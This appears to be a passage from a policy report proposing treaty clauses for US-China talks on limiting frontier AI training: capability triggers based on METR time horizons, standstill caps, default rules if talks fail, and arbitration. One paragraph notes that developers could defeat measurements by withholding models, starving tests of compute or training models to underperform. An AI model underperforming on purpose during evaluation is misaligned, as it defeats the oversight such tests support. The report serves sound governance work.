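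The readings are also imprecise. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for one model's horizon. If horizons double every 3.6 months, models take more than 13 months to get from the bottom of that range to the top, longer than a year of talks.

A computer can mark most of METR's tasks, and models do worse on tasks that a computer can't mark. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful (Newsroom America, 2026, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*). The research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own office work, and none met the standard it expects of employees, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

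Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that figures from inside AI companies show much shorter horizons than METR's chart. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) partly supports him. In October, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, which implies a time horizon of roughly three hours. METR's longest horizon is nine times that. At 3.6 months per doubling, a ninefold increase takes more than eleven months, so a trigger set at 100 hours could go off that much later if measured on OpenAI's tasks instead of METR's.

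A drafter therefore has to specify the tasks and the method as well as the number of hours. Press accounts cannot substitute for this. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, described METR's November result as about a working week, which most people would take to mean 40 hours.

Naam's criticism is more about what models can do at work than about whether a score can serve as a trigger. A score that overstates everyday usefulness can still start talks at a sensible time, provided it rises steadily as models improve. It would be less suitable for setting the limit itself, because a limit based only on easily marked tasks might restrict harmless programming tools and miss a dangerous ability in another field.

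Developers would want low readings if a high one started talks. A company could keep its best model unreleased, give it too little computing time during the test or train it to do badly. Even without cheating, METR's public chart is incomplete. It covers only public models, and in May it had no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. If a treaty waited for METR to publish a figure, the duty to negotiate could fail to start because METR was busy with other models.

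### How much AI speeds up AI research

People who fear a runaway process, in which AI systems build better AI systems ever faster, would prefer a trigger that measures the process itself. Anthropic's safety policy already includes one. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company reaches this threshold when overall progress is, or is about to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI rather than from more computing power.

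METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic gathering evidence about this. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes its main estimate, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Anthropic's own index of test scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR's best guess was that Anthropic's use of AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, as Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, the runaway process that people fear.)

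A threshold of exactly two falls in the middle of those ranges, so people can easily dispute whether it has been met. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this study, concluded on 6 November that Anthropic had probably crossed its threshold already, just after the company told investors that it might do so imminently. On 10 November the company amended its securities filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The word "expect" made an early start possible, but it also made the decision depend on the company's own forecast. States that suspect each other of stalling could not rely on such a test unless someone else made the forecast.

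Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and used it on most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended the decision in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and would give other developers a roadmap for going faster. The second reason would also apply between governments. If China had to prove to the United States how fast its laboratories were improving, it might have to show how they did it.

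Simpler indicators reveal less, but companies can easily inflate or deflate them:

- Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, points out that this does not mean eight times as much research. His models put the gain in each researcher's output at more than double. A company could also change the count just by writing longer or shorter code.
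- In informal polls, Anthropic employees said that the latest model let them work up to twelve times faster. METR called this very weak evidence, Infobae reports. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised the company's staff survey for its small sample and the way it framed its questions.

OpenAI says governments should require AI companies to track and publish indicators like these. That would help negotiators, but METR's experience is a reason not to let published reports alone trigger the duty to negotiate. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR saw both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and said the public one understated the acceleration.

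A trigger requires much less disclosure than a scientific report. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but not the evidence behind them, and a panel could likewise announce only whether a model had crossed the threshold, though the parties would have to trust the panel. METR would be a difficult choice of panel for a treaty with China. It takes no payment for its evaluations, but it accepts access and computing credits from the companies it evaluates. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that those companies decide how much access METR gets.

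### When the talks have to start

A measured trigger has to go off early enough for the talks to finish before models reach the level that the limit is meant to prevent. If the time horizon doubles every d months and the talks last T months, then:

trigger = limit × 2^(−T/d)

The fraction T/d is the number of doublings during the talks, so the formula halves the limit once for each doubling. Suppose, for example, that governments want a limit in force before any model reaches a time horizon of 1,000 hours, about half a year of full-time human work. The table shows the time horizon at which the talks would have to open.

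| Length of talks | d = 7 months | d = 3.6 months | d = 1.8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 552 hours | 315 hours | 99 hours |
| 12 months | 305 hours | 99 hours | 10 hours |
| 30 months | 51 hours | 3 hours | Under a minute |

At the current doubling time of 3.6 months, models would go from 27 hours in November 2026 to 1,000 hours around June 2028. A year of talks spans 3.3 doublings, so to finish by then, the talks would have to begin when models reach about 99 hours, around June 2027. Talks as long as the 30-month ozone negotiations, the fastest of the earlier examples, would have had to begin at about 3 hours, at the end of 2025.

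If d is 7 months, as it was in the original study, the same talks could wait until models reach 305 hours and 51 hours. Models have reached neither, but they would pass 51 hours around June 2027 even at that slower pace.

All of this assumes that the doubling time, d, stays the same throughout the talks. For models released up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential curve fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. But the doubling time has since roughly halved. If AI keeps speeding up AI research, it could halve again, to 1.8 months. A year of talks would then have to start at 10 hours, a level AI has also already passed. The table's last entry, under a minute, mainly shows that 30-month talks would be far too slow at that pace.

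Growth could also slow. Epoch AI found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and companies have focused their training. Since starting the talks too early would only waste some meetings, a drafter who is unsure about d should choose the smaller value.

T also has to include the delays before and after the talks. METR usually needs at least one or two weeks to evaluate a model, a company may use a model internally before anyone outside tests it, and governments need time to approve the result. If these delays add three months to a year of talks, T becomes 15 months and the trigger drops from 99 hours to 56.

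At the current pace, models would reach 56 hours in less than four months, so a fixed date in early 2027 would do nearly the same job as a measured trigger, and more simply. The trigger would still be useful if progress jumped before that date. Negotiators could also use the same test to estimate how much time they had left and to check whether a limit they had agreed on was still tight enough.

### A model trigger clause

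The clause proposed earlier for the United States and China requires talks within thirty days after the agreement enters into force. If the governments would rather wait for a measurement, these paragraphs could replace that starting date:

> 9. The Parties shall open the negotiations within thirty days after the Measurement Panel finds that any AI model in either Party's territory, released or not, has a time horizon of 50 hours or more. If the Panel has made no such finding by 1 March 2027, they shall open the negotiations on that date.
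>
> 10. Each Party shall appoint three members of the Panel. Those six shall choose a chair from a third state. If they have not chosen one within thirty days, the Secretary-General of the United Nations shall do so. The Panel shall decide by majority.
>
> 11. The Panel shall measure time horizons with the tasks and the method in Annex A, at a success rate of 50 per cent, and shall use its central estimate. It may replace tasks but may change the method only with both Parties' consent. It shall keep the tasks secret from developers.
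>
> 12. Each Party shall require developers to notify the Panel within fourteen days after they finish training a model that exceeds their earlier models on the measures in Annex A, and to let the Panel test it. The Panel shall publish its finding and keep all other information secret.
>
> 13. If a developer does not give the Panel access within thirty days after a request, the Panel shall find that the model has a time horizon of 50 hours.
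>
> 14. A Party that disputes a finding may ask three arbitrators, whom the Parties shall appoint under Annex B, to review it within sixty days. A review shall not delay or suspend the negotiations.
>
> 15. In the negotiations, the Parties shall seek a limit that keeps all AI models below a time horizon of 1,000 hours. The Panel shall advise them on the computing power that corresponds to that level and update its advice every six months.

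If d is 3.6 months, the figure of 50 hours leaves almost 16 months before models reach 1,000 hours, which is enough for a year of talks and the likely delays. The date of 1 March 2027 is close to when models would reach 50 hours on the same trend. Governments that sign later, or that expect longer talks, would have to recalculate both the hours and the date.

Paragraph 15 also uses the measurement to guide the talks towards a particular level of capability. This does not conflict with paragraph 4 of the earlier clause, under which neither party has to accept any particular limit. Paragraph 15 calls for a figure in computing power because inspectors can check that more easily than a test score. If 1,000 hours proves to be a poor measure of danger, the parties can agree on a different target.

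Paragraph 13 removes most of the benefit of refusing a test, and paragraph 14 stops a government from delaying the talks by disputing the result. A model trained in secret is harder to deal with, because its developer would not notify anyone and tests of public models might stay below 50 hours for months. The fixed date covers that case, and also the case in which the two governments never appoint a panel.

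## Setting deadlines, interim limits and a result if talks fail

A trigger can get governments to start negotiating by a known date, but a government that wants no limit can still stall by making a small concession every few months until time runs out. Procedural rules can reduce what that government gains by stalling, though they cannot make it want an agreement. Rules on the forum, chair, timetable and mediation keep the talks moving. A standstill restrains training during the talks, and a default rule settles what happens if the deadline passes without an agreement.

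### Keeping the talks moving

In June 2022, members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) adopted an agreement that bans subsidies for illegal fishing, for fishing overfished stocks and for fishing in parts of the high seas that no regional body manages. They left out the most contested subject, subsidies that help fleets grow too large, but promised to keep negotiating on it. Article 12, printed in the Council of the European Union's *Protocol amending the Marrakesh Agreement establishing the World Trade Organization* (2022), gives them four years from the agreement's entry into force to adopt "comprehensive disciplines". If they fail, the whole agreement terminates unless the WTO's General Council decides otherwise. The four years began on 15 September 2025.

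So far the deadline has produced little negotiation. Two weeks after the 48-month period began, the United States refused to treat the existing draft as a basis for further talks, according to South Centre's *Reeling Towards Termination* (2025). The talks then stopped for a year. In March 2026 the members promised only to engage constructively and aim to make recommendations to their next ministerial conference, according to EIN Presswire's *Rules Negotiating Group Chair reports on fisheries subsidies negotiations, next steps* (2026). The chair, Ambassador Leslie Ramsammy of Guyana, used the autumn of 2026 for brainstorming so that negotiations could restart in 2027, as reported in Trade β Blog's *Chair calls for WTO fish subsidy talks to be more concrete, detailed, interactive* (2026). By then almost fourteen of the 48 months had gone. AI negotiators with a single year would run out of time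 after such a slow start, so their agreement should set dates by which particular documents must exist.

The choice of forum affects how easily an unrelated dispute can stop the talks. In 1998 WTO members promised not to charge customs duties on downloads and other electronic transmissions, a moratorium they had to keep renewing at their ministerial conferences. In March 2026 Brazil blocked the renewal to protest the lack of progress on agriculture, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *WTO talks in Yaounde ends in failure with no significant deals* (2026). Business Standard's *WTO talks conclude, no consensus on extension of ecommerce duty moratorium* (2026) reports that members also disagreed about the length of the extension, with the United States wanting five years and others wanting two or none. The moratorium lapsed, and a General Council meeting in October did not revive it, according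 to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

Talks on frontier training should therefore take place in a body that has few members and deals with nothing else. The Executive Council in the Berkeley draft fits that description, but with only two founding members, it would still give each a veto.

When neither government wants to move first, a chair can write a complete draft, though a government can still reject it, as the United States did in the fisheries talks. Mediators can add pressure by hearing both sides and recommending a solution. In 2002, shortly before Timor-Leste became independent, Australia excluded its sea boundaries from compulsory court proceedings. In 2016 Timor-Leste instead started a compulsory conciliation, in which a panel helps the parties but cannot bind them. Australia objected, but the panel went ahead, and the two governments signed a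 boundary treaty in March 2018. The conciliation may not be the only reason they reached agreement, because Australia also faced allegations that it had bugged Timor-Leste's cabinet room during earlier talks.

The following paragraphs could be added to the fifteen already proposed for the United States and China:

| Device | Wording | How a party could still stall |
|---|---|---|
| Forum | "16. The Parties shall negotiate in a council that deals with no other subject." | It can block any decision of the council |
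| Chair | "17. The Parties shall choose a chair from a third state within thirty days. If they do not, the Secretary-General of the United Nations shall appoint one. The chair may call meetings and shall circulate a complete draft agreement within five months after the negotiations open." | It can refuse to work from the chair's draft |
| Timetable | "18. Each Party shall submit a complete draft within three months after the negotiations open. The Parties shall conclude an agreement or end the negotiations within twelve months." | It can submit a draft that it knows the other side will reject |
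| Mediation | "19. If the Parties have not agreed on a text within nine months, three mediators shall hear both of them and publish a recommendation within sixty days." | It can ignore the recommendation |

If the talks open on 1 March 2027, the latest date in paragraph 9, the deadline falls on 1 March 2028, about three months before models would reach a time horizon of 1,000 hours at the current pace. Each device leaves a record of who delayed the talks, but a government that can bear the embarrassment can still wait until March 2028 and then face no restraint.

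### What the law of the sea requires during talks

Countries that dispute a sea boundary often negotiate for decades while oil companies wait to drill. Articles 74(3) and 83(3) of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which BIICL's *Report on the Obligations of States under Articles 74(3) and 83(3)* (2016) analyses, cover this period. Until the countries agree on a boundary, they must make every effort to enter into "provisional arrangements of a practical nature" and not to "jeopardize or hamper" the final agreement. Any provisional arrangement does not affect their boundary claims.

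The requirement to seek an arrangement is itself a duty to negotiate, while the requirement not to jeopardise the final agreement limits from the start what countries may do. The tribunal in *Guyana v. Suriname*, the 2007 case about drilling in disputed waters, applied both requirements.

In 1989 the presidents of Guyana and Suriname agreed that officials should work out how to use the disputed waters jointly. A 1991 memorandum called for further talks within thirty days, but Suriname never sent a delegation. It also did not respond to a new draft from Guyana in 1994. Guyana did not invite Suriname to discuss the drilling until 2 June 2000, hours before Suriname expelled the rig, and gave it 24 hours to send a delegation.

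The tribunal said Guyana could instead have given Suriname official and detailed notice, asked it to cooperate, offered to share the results and let Suriname observe, and offered to share the profits. Suriname could have accepted the late invitation and insisted that drilling stop before the talks continued. Most of these steps would also work for a planned training run, although few laboratories would let a foreign rival observe one.

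The tribunal did not want to freeze all economic activity during a dispute, so it objected mainly to activities with permanent effects. A country may carry out seismic surveys alone, but it generally needs the other's agreement before it drills. For frontier AI, tests on existing models and small experiments are more like surveys, and training a more capable model is more like drilling. Building a data centre is harder to classify, because its owner can leave it idle, but it also lets a company start training the day after the talks fail.

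*Guyana v. Suriname* also shows why drafters should write the standstill into the agreement. After the rig incident, the two countries held several rounds of talks about a provisional arrangement but never reached one. The tribunal found that they had still met their duty to seek an arrangement, because they had negotiated in good faith. For the earlier breaches, it only declared that both countries had broken the convention, and it refused Guyana's claim for compensation.

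According to BIICL, countries that fail to agree on a boundary under the convention remain bound by both interim duties. This rule is worth copying because it prevents either country from escaping those duties by letting the talks collapse.

### Between signature and entry into force

The general law of treaties imposes another restraint, but only after a state has signed or ratified a treaty. Under Article 18 of the 1969 Vienna Convention, which Kritsiotis quotes in *The Object and Purpose of a Treaty's Object and Purpose*, a state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. The same applies to a state that has ratified and is waiting for the treaty to enter into force, provided the wait is not unduly long. Article 18 therefore does not protect a limit on frontier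 training that governments are still negotiating.

Even after signing a treaty, states are bound by less than its full terms until it takes effect. Suppose two states sign a cap of 10^27 FLOP, and ratification takes eight months. During that time, a company in one of them trains a model with 2 × 10^27 FLOP. The other state cannot object simply because the run exceeds the cap, which is not yet in force. It has to argue that the run defeats the treaty's purpose. That argument would be fairly strong if the model had the abilities the treaty was meant to prevent, because complying later could not undo the damage, but weak if the model were unremarkable.

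A state can also end this duty by announcing that it will not ratify, as the United States did in 2002 with the treaty creating the International Criminal Court. Drafters can close most of the gap by providing for provisional application, in which the parties apply some or all of a treaty before it enters into force. The final agreement could say, "The Parties shall apply the ceiling provisionally from the date of signature." Each government would first need the legal power to impose the ceiling on its companies.

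### A standstill for frontier training

A standstill for the United States and China could read:

> 20. While this Agreement is in force, neither Party shall permit a training run that uses more computation than the largest run completed in either Party's territory by the date of signature. This ceiling shall fall by 9 per cent each month from the date the negotiations open.
>
> 21. The ceiling shall apply until an agreement on a limit replaces it. It does not affect either Party's position on what that limit should be.
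>
> 22. Paragraph 20 does not prevent a Party from permitting smaller runs, tests of existing models or the construction of data centres.

The monthly reduction offsets better algorithms. A ceiling that falls by 9% a month drops to about a third of its original level in a year, which matches the slowest rate of algorithmic progress that Barnett cites. To match the fastest rate he cites, the ceiling would have to fall by 29% a month. The parties could start with 9% and let the Measurement Panel recommend another figure.

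Setting the ceiling by the signature date prevents companies from raising it by rushing through a larger run after signature but before the talks open. They could still rush before signature, so negotiators might prefer a date that has already passed. Countries would probably also dispute whose largest run counts. This wording lets the country that is behind train up to the leader's record, which the leader will dislike. If each country had to stay below its own record, the one behind would complain that the agreement locked in its rival's lead.

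The standstill also leaves companies free to buy chips and plan larger runs. Finke warns that developers who expect a time-limited agreement to lapse can use the remaining time to prepare for faster development. A standstill that ended on the deadline would therefore encourage companies to have a large run ready for the next day.

The WTO moratorium on customs duties on electronic transmissions needed consensus to continue, so Brazil was able to end it by withholding consent. Paragraph 21 avoids this problem by having no end date. Its ceiling stays in force until the parties agree to replace it, so a government that stalls remains subject to it.

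### Four results if talks fail

By continuing after the deadline, the ceiling in paragraph 21 already acts as a default rule. Drafters could choose others:

| Default | Result if there is no agreement | Who may prefer to stall |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic termination | An existing agreement ends | Parties that dislike the agreement or never joined it |
| A temporary cap becomes permanent | The standstill continues | Parties that like the temporary cap better than any compromise |
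| Binding majority vote | A majority sets the limit for everyone | Parties that expect to win the vote |
| Final-offer arbitration | Arbitrators choose one side's proposal | Parties that expect the arbitrators to choose theirs |

**Automatic termination.** The fisheries deadline is a rare example of this rule. Nordquist, a deputy director-general of the WTO, called it a "smart commitment mechanism" in a speech carried in EIN Presswire's *DDG Nordquist calls for urgent action on fisheries subsidies at Monaco*. Trade β Blog calls it a time bomb. It puts pressure on governments that want to keep the 2022 agreement. But 42 members, with almost a fifth of the world's sea catch, have not ratified the agreement. Indonesia, the second-largest fishing nation, is among them, so it is not bound by the agreement and would lose little if it ended. An opinion article, The Maritime Executive's *Op-Ed*,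 names Indonesia, India and the United States as the countries that could stall the talks.

Members have also looked for ways to stop the clause from ending the 2022 agreement. In July 2025 one member proposed separating the agreement from the unfinished talks, although South Centre says this would now need a formal amendment. The General Council could save the agreement by consensus. Members could also save it by adopting a weak new text, because the missing rules only have to be adopted by the deadline, not ratified. Article 12 calls for "comprehensive" rules, whereas the negotiating mandate called for "comprehensive and effective" ones. An AI agreement should define exactly what counts as success, such as a numerical ceiling in force by a given date.

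Termination would be a poor default for a standstill on training, because the leading state would be free to race again if talks failed. It could work for a provision that state would want to keep, such as the right to inspect its rival's data centres.

A treaty could make the temporary cap permanent if talks fail. This would put the burden of reaching an agreement on whoever wants a looser limit. However, a country with no frontier laboratories might be happy to leave everyone under the cap indefinitely, which would give it a reason to stall.

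**A binding vote.** Under Article 2(9) of the Montreal Protocol, the parties can tighten the cuts for ozone-destroying chemicals the protocol already lists. They must first try to reach consensus. If they cannot, a two-thirds majority of those voting can decide, as long as it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The decision binds every party, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after official notice, without ratification. Adding a new chemical still requires an amendment, which each state can refuse.

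In 1990 the parties used this procedure to turn a planned halving of CFCs into a complete phase-out by 2000. Two years later they brought the date forward to 1996 for developed countries. They have made all such adjustments by consensus, without holding a vote. The possibility of a vote may have helped them agree, but it is hard to tell how much, because substitutes were also getting cheaper.

With only two parties, a two-thirds vote requires both of them, so it cannot break a deadlock. If ten states belonged to an AI agreement, a majority could outvote the United States or China, and neither would be likely to sign on those terms. Finke suggests a variation that lets a named subset of signatories approve the move to the next phase. The subset could be any two-thirds majority that included at least one of the two powers. Each power would then have to trust the other not to assemble such a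 majority against it.

In **final-offer arbitration**, each side submits one proposal, and the arbitrators must choose one of the two without changing it. An extreme proposal is likely to lose under this rule, whereas ordinary arbitrators may split the difference, which rewards each side for making an extreme demand. American baseball has settled players' salaries this way since the 1970s, and a 2007 protocol to the tax treaty between the United States and Canada uses final-offer arbitration for some disputes between their tax authorities.

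Suppose the leading state proposes a cap of 10^27 FLOP and its rival proposes 10^26. The arbitrators privately think 2 × 10^26 is right, and they compare proposals by ratio. The rival's figure is too low by a factor of two and the leader's is too high by a factor of five, so they choose the rival's. The leader would have won with any figure between 10^26 and 4 × 10^26. The two sides have much more reason to move towards the arbitrators' view if they can roughly predict it, and they may then settle without a ruling.

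The agreement should therefore tell the arbitrators what to aim for, such as the 1,000-hour level in paragraph 15. This method works best for a single number. A package with a cap, inspections and exemptions is harder to judge, and the arbitrators may have to choose between two bad packages.

### When stalling pays

A simple example shows why a default can change a government's decision. Suppose the leading state values an agreed cap at 5, a successful race at 6, a catastrophe at −10 and the default cap at 3. If p is its estimate of the chance that racing ends in catastrophe, the value of racing is:

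6 × (1 − p) − 10 × p = 6 − 16p

If the state puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%, racing is worth 4.4 to it and an agreed cap is worth more, so it signs. But its estimate might fall during the talks, perhaps because a year passes without a serious incident. If the estimate drops below 6.25%, the state would rather stall than accept the cap it wanted a year earlier. At 2%, for example, racing is worth 5.68, which is more than the cap is worth.

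Under a bare duty to negotiate, failed talks lead back to the race, so stalling is worth 5.68 to a state that thinks the danger is small, while the agreed cap is worth 5. If failed talks lead to the default cap instead, stalling is worth only 3, and the state accepts the agreed cap even though it still thinks the danger is small.

**The effect of a right to withdraw.** If the state can leave at once and at no cost, it can let the talks fail, withdraw from the default cap and race. Stalling is worth 5.68 again, and the default has no effect. A notice period restores some of the pressure. Suppose the benefits of each outcome accumulate evenly over the years in which the race would take place. If the state has to spend a fraction f of that time under the default cap before it can leave, stalling is worth:

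3f + 5.68 × (1 − f)

This is less than 5 only if f is above about 25%, so in a four-year race the notice period would have to be slightly more than a year. With the four months that Finke recommends, stalling would be worth about 5.46, which is still more than signing.

These figures assume that the state cannot withdraw from the final agreement. If it can, it might sign the agreed cap and then give notice of withdrawal, so the default would not secure a lasting limit. The example also leaves out the other government, which will stall too if it values the default cap at 5.5 and the best available compromise at 5. A good default has to be somewhat worse for both sides than an agreement, which could mean pairing a cap the leader dislikes with inspections its rival dislikes.

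### Whether a strong default is a hidden limit

A sceptic could object that a default cap requires the agreement it is supposed to produce. The governments promised to negotiate because they could not yet agree on a limit, but a default cap strong enough to stop them stalling is itself a limit they must agree on in advance. A government unwilling to accept a limit openly may also refuse to sign a commitment that includes one as a default.

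The example supports part of this objection. Suppose the leading state still puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% when it decides whether to sign the promise to negotiate. It expects an agreed cap worth 5 if the talks succeed and a default cap worth 3 if they fail. Racing is worth 4.4, so the state will sign only if it thinks the chance of failure is below 30%. Few governments would be that confident about negotiations with a rival.

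A state that expects to learn more about the danger has another reason to hold back from committing. Suppose it thinks that research over the next year is equally likely to move its estimate of the risk to 2% or 18%. If it keeps its freedom, it can race in the safer case and accept a cap in the more dangerous one. The average value is 5.34, compared with 5 for committing to a cap now. But its rival may no longer be willing to agree on a cap a year later. The state would then have to race even at an 18% risk, which is worth 3.12, and the average would fall to 4.4. In this example, keeping its freedom is the better choice only if the state thinks the chance of a later offer is above about 64%.

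**Mild defaults.** A default does not have to be severe, because any cap worth less than 5 to the leading state gives it a reason to prefer an agreement. A milder cap also makes signing less risky, but it requires a longer notice period:

| Value of the default cap | Chance of failed talks the state will accept when it signs | Share of the race that the notice period must cover |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Under 30% | Over 25% |
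| 4 | Under 60% | Over 40% |
| 4.5 | Any | Over 58% |

A state that valued the default cap at 4.5 would sign even if it were certain the talks would fail, because 4.5 is still better than racing at a 10% risk. Negotiators cannot measure values this precisely, and a cap that seems mild to a government may look harsh to its AI companies. Still, the example suggests that drafters should put more effort into making a default last than into making it severe.

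Drafters can also use a **rising default**, which starts as a light restraint and tightens over time. For example, the parties could allow training runs up to three times the previous record for six months after the deadline, then cap them at the record, then lower the cap each month. Leaders may find this easier to sign because the stricter limits come later, but six months may be enough to train the model that the limit was meant to prevent.

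**Procedural defaults.** Governments that won't accept any cap could still agree that failed talks lead to another procedure. Under the law of the sea, if countries cannot agree on a sea boundary within a reasonable time, either can take the dispute to a court or tribunal. However, BIICL notes that a country can opt out, as Australia did. An AI agreement could send the dispute to mediators or require each government to explain its final position in public. Either term would deter few governments from signing, but the leading state in the example would still benefit from stalling unless the embarrassment at least offset its gain of 0.68.

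The objection is therefore right that a default cap is a limit, but the limit can be modest and temporary. The standstill proposed above combines some of the advantages of a mild and a rising default. On the day of signature it stops nobody from repeating the largest run so far. It becomes more costly with time, because it holds back capabilities that companies would otherwise have reached. The governments could add a way out of a long deadlock:

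> 23. If the Parties have not agreed on a limit within the period in paragraph 18, either may ask three arbitrators to replace the ceiling in paragraph 20. The Parties shall appoint the arbitrators under Annex B, and each Party shall propose one ceiling. The arbitrators shall choose the proposal that better serves the aim in paragraph 15, and the Parties shall apply it until they agree on another.

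A government that did not trust arbitrators with this decision could leave out paragraph 23, and the standstill would continue. With or without paragraph 23, the drafters would have to change paragraph 4, which says that the duty to negotiate does not oblige either party to accept any particular limit. They could add "except as provided in paragraphs 20 to 23". This wording would make it harder to persuade governments to accept the default, but neither could later claim to have overlooked it.

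## Enforcing the duty against a state

Suppose State A and State B from the earlier example have signed the full agreement. Four months later, State A has submitted no written proposals, although paragraph 6 required two by then. No police force will make State A negotiate, so State B has to prove the breach, notify State A, and find a tribunal that has power over both states and can order something useful. If no tribunal has that power, State B can respond on its own, but it must act lawfully.

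The proof should already be in the monitor's files. State B should then send a letter as soon as the first sixty days have passed, naming the paragraph, the missing proposal and the date it was due. Under the articles on state responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, an injured state must give notice of its claim and may say how the other state should put things right. Prompt notice matters because, as Tael points out, a state can lose its claim by waiving it or by accepting that it has lapsed. The Marshall Islands never sent such a letter, and it lost three cases largely for that reason.

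### Why a court usually lacks power

The International Court of Justice can decide a case only if both states have consented. They can refer a dispute to it together, or sign a treaty with a clause that lets either of them sue. A state can also make a general declaration accepting cases from any other state that has made one. In July 2024 the United Nations' *Declarations Recognizing as Compulsory the Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice* listed 74 states with such declarations in force. China and Russia were not among them. The United States ended its acceptance in the 1980s, after Nicaragua sued it for supporting armed rebels.

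Neither the United States nor China could therefore take the other to the Court over a promise to negotiate, unless they had separately agreed to allow it. Even then, if the loser ignored the judgment, the winner could ask the UN Security Council to act, but both countries have a veto there.

### The Marshall Islands cases

Between 1946 and 1958 the United States tested nuclear weapons in the Marshall Islands, which it governed for most of that time under a UN trusteeship. In April 2014 the Marshall Islands, by then independent, sued the nine states it believed had nuclear weapons. It said they had failed in their duty under Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to negotiate disarmament. India and Pakistan never joined that treaty, so its claims against them relied on customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they regard them as binding.

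Six of the nine states (China, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States) had no declaration in force accepting the Court's jurisdiction. The Marshall Islands invited each of them to accept it for its own case, but none did, and those six cases went no further. Britain, India and Pakistan had made declarations and had to respond.

The International Court of Justice's *Obligations concerning Negotiations relating to Cessation of the Nuclear Arms Race* (2016) sets out the claim against Britain. The Marshall Islands accused Britain of opposing other states' efforts to start disarmament talks while improving its nuclear weapons and planning to keep them indefinitely. It asked the court to declare this a breach and to order Britain to comply within a year, if necessary by starting the negotiations itself.

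The judges never reached that question. Britain raised five objections, and they needed only one, that there had been no dispute between the two countries when the case began. For a dispute to exist, the state being sued must have known, or must have been unable not to know, that the other state opposed its views. The Marshall Islands offered four kinds of evidence:

- **Its own statements.** In September 2013 its foreign minister urged all nuclear states to "intensify efforts" on disarmament, which the judges read as encouragement. In February 2014 it told a conference in Mexico that states with nuclear arsenals were failing to meet their legal obligations. That was an accusation, but it did not mention anything Britain had done, the conference was about the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons, and Britain was not there.
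- **The lawsuit itself.** The judges replied that a lawsuit cannot create the dispute it needs, because the other state would have no chance to respond before being sued.
- **Votes at the United Nations.** The Marshall Islands had voted for a 2013 resolution calling for urgent negotiations, and Britain against. But such resolutions contain many proposals, and a vote on the whole text does not show what a state thinks of each one.
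- **Britain's conduct.** This could not help, because the Marshall Islands had never told Britain which conduct it objected to.

British officials had visited the Marshall Islands before the case, and nobody had raised the matter with them.

The judges split eight to eight on whether there was a dispute with Britain, and the president's casting vote decided the question. They then held by 9 votes to 7 that the case could not continue. India won by 9 votes to 7 and 10 to 6, according to the International Court of Justice's *The Court upholds the objection to jurisdiction raised by India* (2016). Pakistan also won by 9 votes to 7, according to McNair Chambers' *ICJ Holds No Jurisdiction to Hear Marshall Islands Cases*. The vote on whether a dispute existed was closer in Britain's case because Vice-President Abdulqawi Yusuf sided with India and Pakistan but not with Britain. In his dissent,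 he argued that a dispute with Britain was already emerging before the lawsuit and could take full shape during it.

In *Separate opinion of Judge Tomka*, Tomka accepts that there was a dispute with Britain but raises a different problem, which no letter could have solved. He argues that disarmament needs the cooperation of all states, especially the nuclear ones, so a court cannot judge one nuclear state's position without considering the others.

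Britain then made a second case of this kind almost impossible. It changed its declaration in February 2017, and the government's statement in Parallel Parliament's *International Court of Justice* (2017) linked the change to the Marshall Islands case. Under the new text, published in the International Court of Justice's *United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (2017), a state must give Britain six months' written notice before suing it. The declaration also excludes claims about nuclear weapons unless the other four nuclear-weapon states under the treaty have consented and take part. Britain can add further exceptions at any time, with immediate effect.

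### Clauses on notice and jurisdiction

An AI agreement should therefore contain its own route to a tribunal, which neither government can close by changing a declaration:

Under paragraphs 24 and 25 of the Agreement, a Party that believes the other has broken the Agreement must send it a written notice that names the paragraph, the conduct and the remedy it seeks. If the other Party has not accepted the claim in full within fourteen days, a dispute exists, and either Party may submit it to three arbitrators, whom the Parties must appoint under Annex B. The arbitrators may order interim measures and may proceed if a Party does not take part. They must decide within sixty days, and their decision binds both Parties.

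Paragraph 24 settles the question on which the Marshall Islands lost its case. Its notice period is short because six months would use up half of a one-year negotiation. The parties also need arbitrators who can act quickly, since the International Court of Justice took more than 29 months to decide that it could not hear the Marshall Islands' claims.

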